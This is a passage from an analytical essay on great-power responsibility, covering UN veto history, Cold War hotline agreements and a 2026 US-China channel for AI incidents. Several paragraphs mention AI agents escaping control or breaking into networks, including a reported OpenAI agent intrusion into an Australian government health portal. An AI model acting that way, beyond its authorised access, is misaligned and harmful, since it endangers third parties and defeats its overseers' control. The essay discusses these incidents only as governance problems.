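Veto totals are a poor measure of how responsibly each state has behaved. A third of Russia's vetoes blocked applications for membership, mostly in the early years, when the UN had a pro-Western majority. With that majority, the United States did not need to use its veto until 1970. Since then it has cast more vetoes than any other permanent member, most often to protect Israel. The totals also leave out draft resolutions that never came to a vote because a permanent member had threatened to block them.

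Permanent members have sometimes served order by withholding their vetoes. Britain, France and the United States had strong economic ties with South Africa, and between 1974 and 1981 they jointly vetoed ten drafts on the country and its occupation of Namibia. In November 1977, however, they allowed a mandatory arms embargo, one of only two sanctions regimes that the Council imposed during the Cold War. South Africa responded by building up its own arms industry, so the embargo was far from a complete success. But it made weapons harder to get for a government that had recently invaded Angola, and it met one of the demands for just change that Bull thought great powers should heed.

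Permanent members have also used the veto to shield themselves. On 25 February 2022, a day after beginning its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the invasion. The Council then referred the matter to the General Assembly by a procedural vote, which Russia could not veto. On 2 March the Assembly deplored Russia's aggression, but it can only recommend action, and Russia can veto any sanctions in the Council. In December 1989 the United States, joined by Britain and France, vetoed a condemnation of its invasion of Panama.

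### Tying the privilege to conduct

The Charter's one rule against judging one's own case has largely lapsed. Security Council Report notes that India, Britain and Egypt abstained from votes on their own disputes eight times between 1946 and 1951. One scholar counted 16 failures to abstain between 1952 and 1990, and members have complied extremely rarely since 1960. Other states never found a way to enforce the rule.

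Reformers have since tried to attach new conditions to the veto. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members voluntarily agree as a group not to use it in cases of mass atrocity. Their declaration describes the veto as "not a privilege, but an international responsibility". By March 2026, 107 states supported the proposal, but no permanent member other than France did, so there is no collective agreement.

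A group of smaller states launched a code of conduct in the same year. Its supporters promise that, as permanent or elected members, they will not vote against any credible draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Of the 130 states that have made this promise, only Britain and France are permanent members, and both had already stopped using the veto, which they last cast over Panama. China, Russia and the United States, which have cast all 88 vetoes since 1990, have not joined.

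The reform of April 2022 was the first to require a UN body to act. Liechtenstein led the campaign for it, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the Assembly must now debate the situation within ten working days, unless it is already meeting on the subject in an emergency session. The vetoing state may speak first but does not have to speak. By the end of 2025 the Assembly had held 13 of these debates, and every vetoing state had chosen to explain its veto.

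The rule has made vetoes more public but not rarer. In 2024 permanent members blocked seven draft resolutions, the most since 1986. The debates might have prevented other vetoes, but great-power relations worsened over the same years and nobody can separate the two effects. The reform passed because it left the veto power intact. Britain, France and the United States could co-sponsor it while giving up little, and could embarrass Russia by doing so.

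### The Council discusses AI

The Council held its first meeting on the risks of AI in July 2023. China warned that the technology must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired another meeting in 2024, and South Korea chaired a third in September 2025.

On 23 September 2026 the Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify compliance and international reporting of serious incidents. Altman said that no person, company or country should use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council on Risks* (2026) reports that he also said anyone who claimed to be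 AI's only trustworthy steward could use that belief "to justify almost anything else". His warning applies to OpenAI too. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio rejected the idea that companies are trapped in a race, calling the race "the product of choices".

The permanent members differed on how to regulate AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that France asked for an international framework, while Britain said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. China called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The United States opposed a global regulator and wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practice. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly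 that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

If the Council found that an AI system threatened international peace, it could in principle order states to cut the communications links the system used, because Article 41 allows it to interrupt "means of communication". But the United States could veto an order against an American system, and China could veto one against a Chinese system. The two leading AI states therefore already have the strongest legal protection the Charter offers, which they received for reasons unrelated to AI.

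### Who could take the role back?

The United States and China are the only permanent members that lead in frontier AI. Britain and France have capable researchers and Russia has a large nuclear arsenal, but none of the three is close to leading. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry but have no permanent seats. The 1945 list was also partly accidental. France at first signalled it would not take a seat, and Roosevelt for a time wanted one for Brazil. A similar list of AI powers could go out of date much faster than the 1945 one did.

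Other states cannot remove a permanent member without its consent. Under Article 108 of the United Nations Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two thirds of all members, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council". A permanent member could therefore block an amendment that the other 192 members had ratified. It could also veto its own expulsion, because the Assembly can expel a member only on the Council's recommendation.

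The Council can change, however. In December 1963 the General Assembly voted to add four elected seats. France and the Soviet Union voted against the change, and Britain and the United States abstained, yet all four had ratified it by August 1965. The White House told senators that the amendments would strengthen the UN as a force for peace (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 1965). In 1971 the Assembly transferred China's place from the government in Taiwan to the government in Beijing, over American opposition. These cases show that outsiders can enlarge the Council and decide which government represents a permanent member. But the enlargement left every veto in place, and China kept its permanent seat.

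The most important lesson for AI is to decide in advance what happens when states disagree about renewing a role. Under the Charter, deadlock preserves the privilege. An AI agreement could instead give the United States and China a special say over inspections that would lapse after five years unless two thirds of the other members renewed it. The two states would then have a reason to keep the others satisfied. The agreement could also follow Evatt by letting each of them refuse to send its own inspectors abroad, without letting either block the publication of an incident report.

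However, the two states might refuse such terms, and Connally's threat worked in 1945 because the smaller states believed it. Permanence may also keep powerful states inside an organisation. The League lost Japan, Germany and Italy and expelled the Soviet Union, whereas none of the five permanent members has ever left the UN. If the veto is the reason, an AI agreement might lose the members it most needs if others can withdraw their role. But a state that refuses a temporary role gets no legal privilege, while a permanent role would be almost impossible to undo if it went wrong.

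The case against fixed roles would be weaker if China, Russia and the United States joined the code of conduct and then let through a resolution against a close ally, because that would show that states with permanent privileges can still be held to standards of conduct. It would also be weaker if the leading AI states repeatedly withdrew from agreements with expiry dates but stayed in comparable ones that gave them permanent rights. The most striking counterexample would be a permanent member voluntarily giving up its veto, which none has done so far.

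## Whether rival powers manage crises together, from the Cold War to AI

Bull defended the great powers by pointing to the services they perform, although a permanent member of the UN Security Council keeps its veto however it behaves. One of these services is controlling crises among themselves, which requires rivals to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several agreements for this purpose, and the United States and China have begun to do something similar for AI. If the United States and China kept an AI accident from turning into a war, that would be the clearest example of a leading AI state helping to manage international order.

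### What a crisis asks of rivals

In a crisis, each government wants both to get its way and to avoid a war, but steps that help with one aim often endanger the other. The American political scientist Alexander George, who studied Cold War confrontations, thought that leaders had to limit both their demands and the force they used to back them. He also thought they had to keep close control of their armed forces, slow events down so that the other side could think, and leave it an acceptable way out.

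Rival powers can't manage a crisis together if they misread each other, and slow messages make misreading likely. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from Khrushchev to Kennedy took about twelve hours to reach Washington from Moscow. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled handing his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle.

### Five agreements

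In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link between their capitals. The hotline used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of translation errors. Operators tested it every hour, but the agreement let the leaders decide when to use it.

The Accidents Agreement of September 1971 required each side to tell the other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Each side also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, or interference with those systems, if they created such a risk. It also had to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

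Before the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, American and Soviet ships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear, use agreed signals, and refrain from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Naval officers from the two countries met regularly to discuss complaints.

In June 1973 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, the broadest and vaguest of the five. It committed both governments to consult urgently whenever a risk of nuclear war appeared, even if the risk came from a dispute between other countries.

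In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in Washington and Moscow, staffed day and night. The centres mostly handle routine notices, such as those of missile movements or test dates. The United States and Russia exchanged about 25,000 of these notices under the New START treaty before Russia stopped sending them in 2023.

### Messages sent, missed and ignored

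American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in earnest during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages in a week, including both reassurances and threats. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and President Johnson sent aircraft to investigate. He used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying, so that Soviet leaders would not think the United States was entering the war. Two days later the Soviet premier, Kosygin, used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped advancing into Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. A ceasefire took hold that day.

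Another Arab-Israeli war tested the 1973 agreement four months after it was signed. On 24 October, Brezhnev wrote that if the Americans would not join him in sending troops to enforce a ceasefire, he might have to consider acting alone. That night the United States put its forces, including nuclear ones, on higher alert without first consulting Moscow, so the broad promise of urgent consultation failed the first time it was needed. In the same weeks, roughly 150 American and Soviet ships crowded the Mediterranean without a serious collision. The 1972 rules probably deserve some credit, though both navies also had strong reasons to be careful.

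In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite signaled that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, and the outside world learned of it only in the 1990s. The 1971 agreement covered this kind of danger, but a government that has nearly made a terrible mistake does not want to tell its enemy. Six weeks after the false alarm, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft on alert. Historians disagree about how close this came to war, but none of the agreements prevented the misunderstanding.

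The nearest precedent for an AI channel is a line for cyber incidents that the United States and Russia added to their risk reduction centres in 2013. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The line worked, and Moscow confirmed receipt the next day, but after the election it denied the accusation.

China has often declined to answer American officials during crises. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach officials in Beijing. In August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between senior commanders, and American officials said calls to Chinese officers went unanswered. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports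 that meetings on safety at sea, which dated from a 1998 agreement, stopped that month and did not resume until April 2024. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing refused a call from the American defence secretary.

Some Chinese officials and strategists explain this reluctance by comparing a reliable emergency line to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. They argue that American forces would patrol more boldly near China if they knew a phone call could contain the consequences. The argument has some merit, and it also applies to AI, because a government that trusts its hotline may let its laboratories take risks it would otherwise have stopped. But once two aircraft have collided, refusing to answer the hotline leaves everyone less safe, including people in countries that were not involved.

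### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of the technology, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the meeting ended without a joint statement.

Presidents Biden and Xi reached a firmer agreement in Lima that November. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary included the same point. It is hard to name anything either country had to change as a result, but both governments put the same commitment in writing.

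On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks, though this was the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. Within a week, after Xi visited the White House, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House wording in AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) is close to the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

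The two governments disagreed mildly about what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

The division of responsibility is also odd. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, also lead the AI dialogue and had already held a first session in September. Military crisis communication is separate. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes a planned memorandum on it, and Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a working group of the two militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese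 military network, it is not obvious whether treasury or military officials should handle communication between the two governments.

By mid-November the incident channel was still not operating. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the two sides were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials. Washington and Moscow did roughly the same before they set up their hotline in 1963, though their communications were much slower.

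### Two accounts of one conversation

After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that both favoured at least minimal safeguards. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that when a journalist asked what these would be, he replied that they had not discussed definitions. The next day he announced that they would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us", although he had previously argued that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details or dates.

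Bessent gave the fullest American account in the CNBC interview where he defended the American lead. The Straits Times quotes him as saying the presidents agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. A little later he described the agreement as covering any "major military operation", which is much narrower. That version would allow an army to let software choose targets for small raids, which the first would prohibit.

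The Chinese account is different again. Rediff (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is Xi's position, not a joint commitment, and it does not mention weapons. The two accounts are compatible, but neither implies the other. For example, an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in ten seconds is involved in the decision but doesn't really control it. A government could also keep the power to switch a system off while letting it open fire by itself.

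The agreement Bessent described does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war unless somebody sets clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but it is better evidence of an agreement.

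### Which incidents deserve a call?

The public announcements do not define an AI incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash, and who sits at each end of the line. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has explained what should happen after an alert.

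Experts who spoke to VOA described different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested unauthorised access by an AI agent to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would lead to far more calls than Chan's.

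It is hard to decide how sensitive the trigger for warnings should be, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that laboratories in one country record 1,000 suspicious events a year and that 10 of them are dangerous to the other country. A sensitive trigger catches 9 of the 10, but also a tenth of the harmless events. The other government then gets 108 warnings, of which only one in twelve matters, and its officials will ignore them. A stricter trigger catches 6 of the dangerous events and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. That makes about 16 warnings, of which 6 matter, but 4 dangerous events go unreported, so officials should not fully trust the channel.

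The Cold War governments partly avoided this problem by having more than one channel. The risk reduction centres could handle thousands of routine notices, while leaders saved the hotline for emergencies. In a similar proposal, Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Most other incidents could presumably stay with technical staff.

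The content of a warning is harder to settle. A useful warning would have to include which system was involved, what it can do and how it got loose, and a rival would want all of that information for other reasons too. In September Trump said of the American lead, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. He adds that each government first needs a domestic system that requires its companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot warn the other side about an incident it doesn't know about.

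The researcher Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, doubted that either government could assure the other that a runaway agent was not a deliberate attack. A government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. Evidence, such as the agent's activity logs, is therefore more convincing than a promise, and the most convincing message would include whatever the victim needs to shut the agent down. An attacker would be reluctant to send that, because it would end the attack.

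### Who else hears the warning

Third countries would benefit if the channel between Washington and Beijing prevented a war, but they might never receive the warnings sent through it. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal, and nothing Washington or Beijing has published about the channel would have entitled Australia to a warning.

States agreed to much more after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident only two days later, after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the radiation. By the end of September, governments had negotiated and adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Under the convention, if an accident releases radioactive material that might cross a border and affect another state's safety, the state concerned must immediately notify the countries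 that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

| | Accidents Agreement, 1971 | Early notification convention, 1986 | US-China AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A possible nuclear detonation, or unexplained signs on warning systems, with a risk of war | A release of radiation that may affect another state's safety | No public definition |
| Who hears | The other superpower | Affected states and the Agency | The other leading AI state |
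| Contents | Little detail | Time, place, likely cause, nature of the release, weather and protective measures | No public list |
| Outside check | The rival's own surveillance | Radiation monitors abroad | None announced |

The convention has weaknesses too. It does not define how much radiation is significant, so the state that has the accident makes the first judgement. It also has no penalties. States do not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five nuclear-weapon states said they would do so voluntarily. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no state sent a notification.

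Anyone could measure the ruthenium, but an AI agent leaves traces mainly in the records of the computers it enters, and those records may not show who built it or whether anyone intended the intrusion. Outsiders are therefore less able to catch a government that stays silent about an incident, so a duty to notify matters more for AI.

Washington and Beijing could share the technical account of an incident with each other and send affected states a short notice with the date, the symptoms and the remedy. A defender of the bilateral channel could argue that two governments can act faster than a hundred, and that neither would report an embarrassing flaw if hostile states and criminals might hear of it. This is a good reason to keep some details between the two governments, but it does not justify leaving a hospital in a third country unaware that an agent is inside its network.

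### The fear of joint rule

The 1973 agreement already worried other countries. It covered risks arising from those countries' quarrels, yet the superpowers were "free to inform" allies and the United Nations about their consultations but did not have to. After the October war, the French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, complained that the superpowers had treated Europe as a "nonperson".

Trump has revived the worry by calling his meetings with Xi the "G2", a term for joint leadership by the United States and China. TRT World's *Trump describes meeting with Xi as ‘G2’* traces the idea to the American economist C. Fred Bergsten and the strategist Zbigniew Brzezinski in the late 2000s. It also quotes a Beijing commentator who rejects domination by two countries. Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, where he said that the three countries "hold joint responsibility for maintaining international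 peace". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that smaller states feared the three men wanted to divide the world into spheres of influence.

The results suggest that joint rule is some way off. The three leaders talked for about 70 minutes and, on nuclear risks, agreed only to continue the discussion. According to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, they did agree that the International Criminal Court had exceeded its jurisdiction and that government officials should be immune from its prosecutions. Putin is wanted by the court, and the United States has imposed sanctions on it.

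For AI, much depends on whom the "joint guardrails" bind. If they restrain American and Chinese laboratories, other countries get safety without giving anything up, and have little reason to object to being left out of the negotiations. It would be joint rule if the two governments used them to decide what Brazil or India may build. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump again rejected global regulation in November. China says it wants the United Nations to have a central role and, in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, presents the bilateral talks as a step towards that. But so far it has accepted a channel that is closed to other states.

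The G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December gives the two governments a chance to include others, since its members are 19 states, the European Union and the African Union, but the signs are not very encouraging. Patrick (2026) reports in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that Washington had cut back the agenda by July and was treating the summit as a setting for Trump and Xi. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), on a German investors' site, relays a report that the two presidents will discuss AI regulation there. Gândul's *Trump confirmă participarea Rusiei la summitul G20 de la Miami* (2026) reports that Russia will send a delegation, but as of 2 December nobody had announced another meeting of the three leaders.

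### What performing the duty would look like

Opening a channel is weak evidence of responsibility, because both governments want one for their own protection. How they run it will be better evidence.

Each government could start by legally requiring its laboratories to report serious incidents within a fixed time, publishing the kinds of event that trigger a warning, and naming the office that answers the line. The two governments could also test the line on a schedule, as the hotline's operators did. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for such practice in their title, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*. These steps are easy, so a government's failure to take them would be more informative than its taking them.

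It would be much more impressive if Washington or Beijing told the other about its own escaped agent before the other noticed, because most governments would be tempted to stay silent, as the Soviet Union did in 1983. The next crisis over Taiwan will be a second hard test. If American officials keep sending AI warnings during it, and Chinese officials keep answering them while cancelling other meetings, both will have treated the channel as an obligation rather than a favour they can withdraw.

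Other countries will want to know whether the warnings reach them. Suppose that after two years, independent researchers identify 20 incidents in which American or Chinese systems caused serious harm abroad. If the responsible governments had promptly warned the affected states in 15 cases and could explain the other five, they would have a respectable record. If they had warned each other in 15 cases but the affected states in only two, they would have protected themselves while leaving most of the affected states to discover the problem on their own.

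## How US and Chinese claims to be the responsible AI power are received

The US and Chinese governments were both describing themselves as responsible leaders in AI long before they agreed on a channel for AI incidents. If Clark is right that other states bestow this role, neither government can give it to itself. Other countries have begun to respond by signing agreements and voting at the United Nations, and pollsters have surveyed some of their citizens.

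### "Responsible major country"

Chinese officials have used this phrase regularly since the late 1990s, when they cited China's refusal to devalue its currency during the Asian financial crisis. In 2005 Robert Zoellick, the American deputy secretary of state, urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder", which implied that it was not one yet and that Washington would judge when it was. The Chinese word *daguo* can also mean "great power", but official translators prefer "major country", which is consistent with Bull's advice that great powers should not make their special position too explicit.

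China set out what responsibility meant for AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The initiative supported talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, and opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. China's action plan of July 2025 called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). A year later, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that governments must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control".

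China promises both safety and access. Its ambassador to the UN stressed access in May 2026, when he called China "a provider of public goods" in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2026). He wanted to make sure that AI was not reserved for rich countries. But the two promises can conflict, because spreading capable systems widely also spreads the means to misuse them.

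Fu Ying, the former vice-minister, recalls saying in 2019 that the United States and China "bear significant governance responsibilities", though she accuses Washington of putting narrow self-interest first. In an interview that Pekingnology published, Xue Lan goes further. He describes China as taking on responsibilities "commensurate with its technological development", sees little reason to expect more from the United States at present, and concludes that this makes Chinese leadership more important. His argument is stronger where it bases China's duties on its capacity than where it relies on US shortcomings, which would not show that China is qualified to lead.

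### From safeguards to dominance

In his executive order on AI of October 2023, President Biden wrote that American leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes" but also means developing safeguards and promoting them abroad. Two days later, Vice-President Harris told an audience in London that America could build a global consensus in a way no other country could.

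President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published that July, opens with his statement that "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative. The plan kept some safety work, including government tests of frontier systems for national security risks, but criticised international bodies that promoted burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct. That September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

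Bessent has since brought back some of the language of responsibility. In May 2026 he was still explaining American talks with China by relative strength, saying they were possible "because we are in the lead", as Avcioglu (2026) reports in *US can hold AI talks with China*. In his November speech he wanted to show how two nations could "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", according to The Straits Times. By speaking of two nations, he treated China as a fellow leader with responsibilities of its own, although two months before the speech he had been dividing the contestants into good guys and bad guys.

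### Four questions for both governments

China imposes more rules on AI at home than the United States does. Fu Ying lists regulations on generative AI, recommendation algorithms and the labelling of synthetic content, and a safety framework updated in September 2025. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, companies must submit chatbots that could sway public opinion to a security assessment, and the output must reflect "core socialist values". Those measures cover services offered to the public in China, but not systems that a laboratory uses only internally or offers only to foreigners, so they do little for a user in Kenya.

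The United States has no comparable federal law. While it was in force, Biden's order required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models. California passed a law in September 2025 that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Three months later, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The federal government has, however, stopped particular models, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Intervening case by case can be effective, but other countries can't predict when an administration will do it, or for whose benefit.

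The United States and China have each accepted very few international limits on AI, and none that carry penalties. Both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a non-binding declaration on military AI, but the United States and China did not. The same month, the UN General Assembly approved the members of a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. This supports China's claim to be the responsible power only slightly, because the panel writes reports and cannot restrain anyone.

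Neither the United States nor China gives foreign inspectors a right to enter its AI laboratories. American companies have voluntarily agreed to let Britain's AI Security Institute test some models before release, and Chinese companies appear to have announced nothing similar. Many Chinese companies do publish their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so anyone with enough computing power can examine the models. This is real openness, but it comes after the decision to release, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

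China's diplomacy may also make inspection harder. China filed a doctrine of "digital sovereignty" at the United Nations in July 2026, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). A small country could use such a doctrine to resist foreign technology companies, and China could use it to keep foreign inspectors out of Shanghai.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, has published one of the few comparisons of developers in both countries. In July 2025 it graded five American-owned companies and two Chinese ones on the same criteria. The highest grade was a C+, and both Chinese companies failed. The grades are better evidence of openness than of safety, because the institute relied heavily on what companies had published and acknowledged that Chinese firms face different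 disclosure expectations.

American officials have bluntly rejected calls to slow AI development, most of all Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that the United States could not pause because China would not. Chinese officials sound more receptive. MIRI quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023, China's UN ambassador said that people must be able to press the stop button at critical moments.

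The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI. It therefore has a reason to look for signs that China would agree, and its memo compiles statements without checking them against conduct. Even this favourable collection contains no official offer to pause. One scientist it quotes, Yi Zeng, signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause, but he did not commit his government. When Pekingnology's interviewer asked Xue whether a pause could work, he answered that AI might begin to improve itself without human engineers and that the world must avoid this stage, but he did not propose to stop anything. The Chinese government has set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption for AI agents and new smart devices by 2027. Fast adoption is hardly evidence of caution about the most dangerous research, though the two are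 compatible.

China has the better record on domestic regulation and on support for UN bodies, while the United States has the better record on letting a foreign government test models before release. *China's AI wave*, a column in Dawn, is sceptical of both countries. Dawn is published in Pakistan, which has joined the organisation that China founded, so the criticism of China does not come from a rival country. The column blames American "isolationism and heavy-handed protectionism" for leaving a gap, and expects China to fill it by making poorer countries dependent on its technology, much as it did by exporting 5G networks and surveillance equipment.

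### Sponsors of two resolutions

The United States and China each co-sponsored the other's 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on AI. More than 120 countries co-sponsored the American resolution on safe AI in March, and more than 140 co-sponsored the Chinese resolution on building AI capacity in July, so dozens of states must have sponsored both.

A government that co-sponsors a resolution shows that it finds the text acceptable and wants others to know it. So many governments supported both the US resolution in March and the Chinese one in July that their co-sponsorship cannot show which country they consider more responsible. The United States and China also co-sponsored each other's resolutions, and it would be absurd to infer that each was recognising the other's leadership. Both resolutions covered only non-military AI, so they did not address the risk from military AI, which great powers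 are especially well placed to create.

### The organisation in Shanghai

Joining the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) takes a little more commitment. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Russia, Brazil, Serbia and others, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, as Cao and Sun (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

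SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's first 37 countries and cites a Chinese estimate that they contain nearly half of the world's population. That estimate looks high, since they have roughly 3.3 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, or about 40%. The total also includes 1.4 billion people in China, which can't confer a role on itself. The other 36 countries account for a little under a quarter of the world's population.

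The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union signed in July. India is not on SESEC's list either. In February it had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. But countries have not split neatly into two blocs. In South-East Asia, Indonesia and Malaysia signed at once, Vietnam and Brunei followed two weeks later, and Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines had not signed by then. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* attributes these early differences to development needs, regulatory priorities and technology partnerships more than to any choice of side.

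Signing the WAICO agreement has limited legal effect. Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, explains that the agreement covers only civilian AI and sets no conditions for entry. A state is not normally bound by such a treaty until it ratifies it, and many signatories are slow to ratify treaties. The agreement needs only three ratifications to come into force. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Russian government has also accepted it, by a decree that took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

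WAICO's members did not give China any formal privilege. They are to decide by consensus or, failing that, by two thirds of those present and voting, and two thirds of the members must attend. If all 38 ratified, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could pass a decision that China opposed. Members can leave on a year's notice, so by the tests for a conferred role, WAICO does better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty on letting states withdraw. But WAICO gives China only the role of host and does not permit it to expose the other members to risk.

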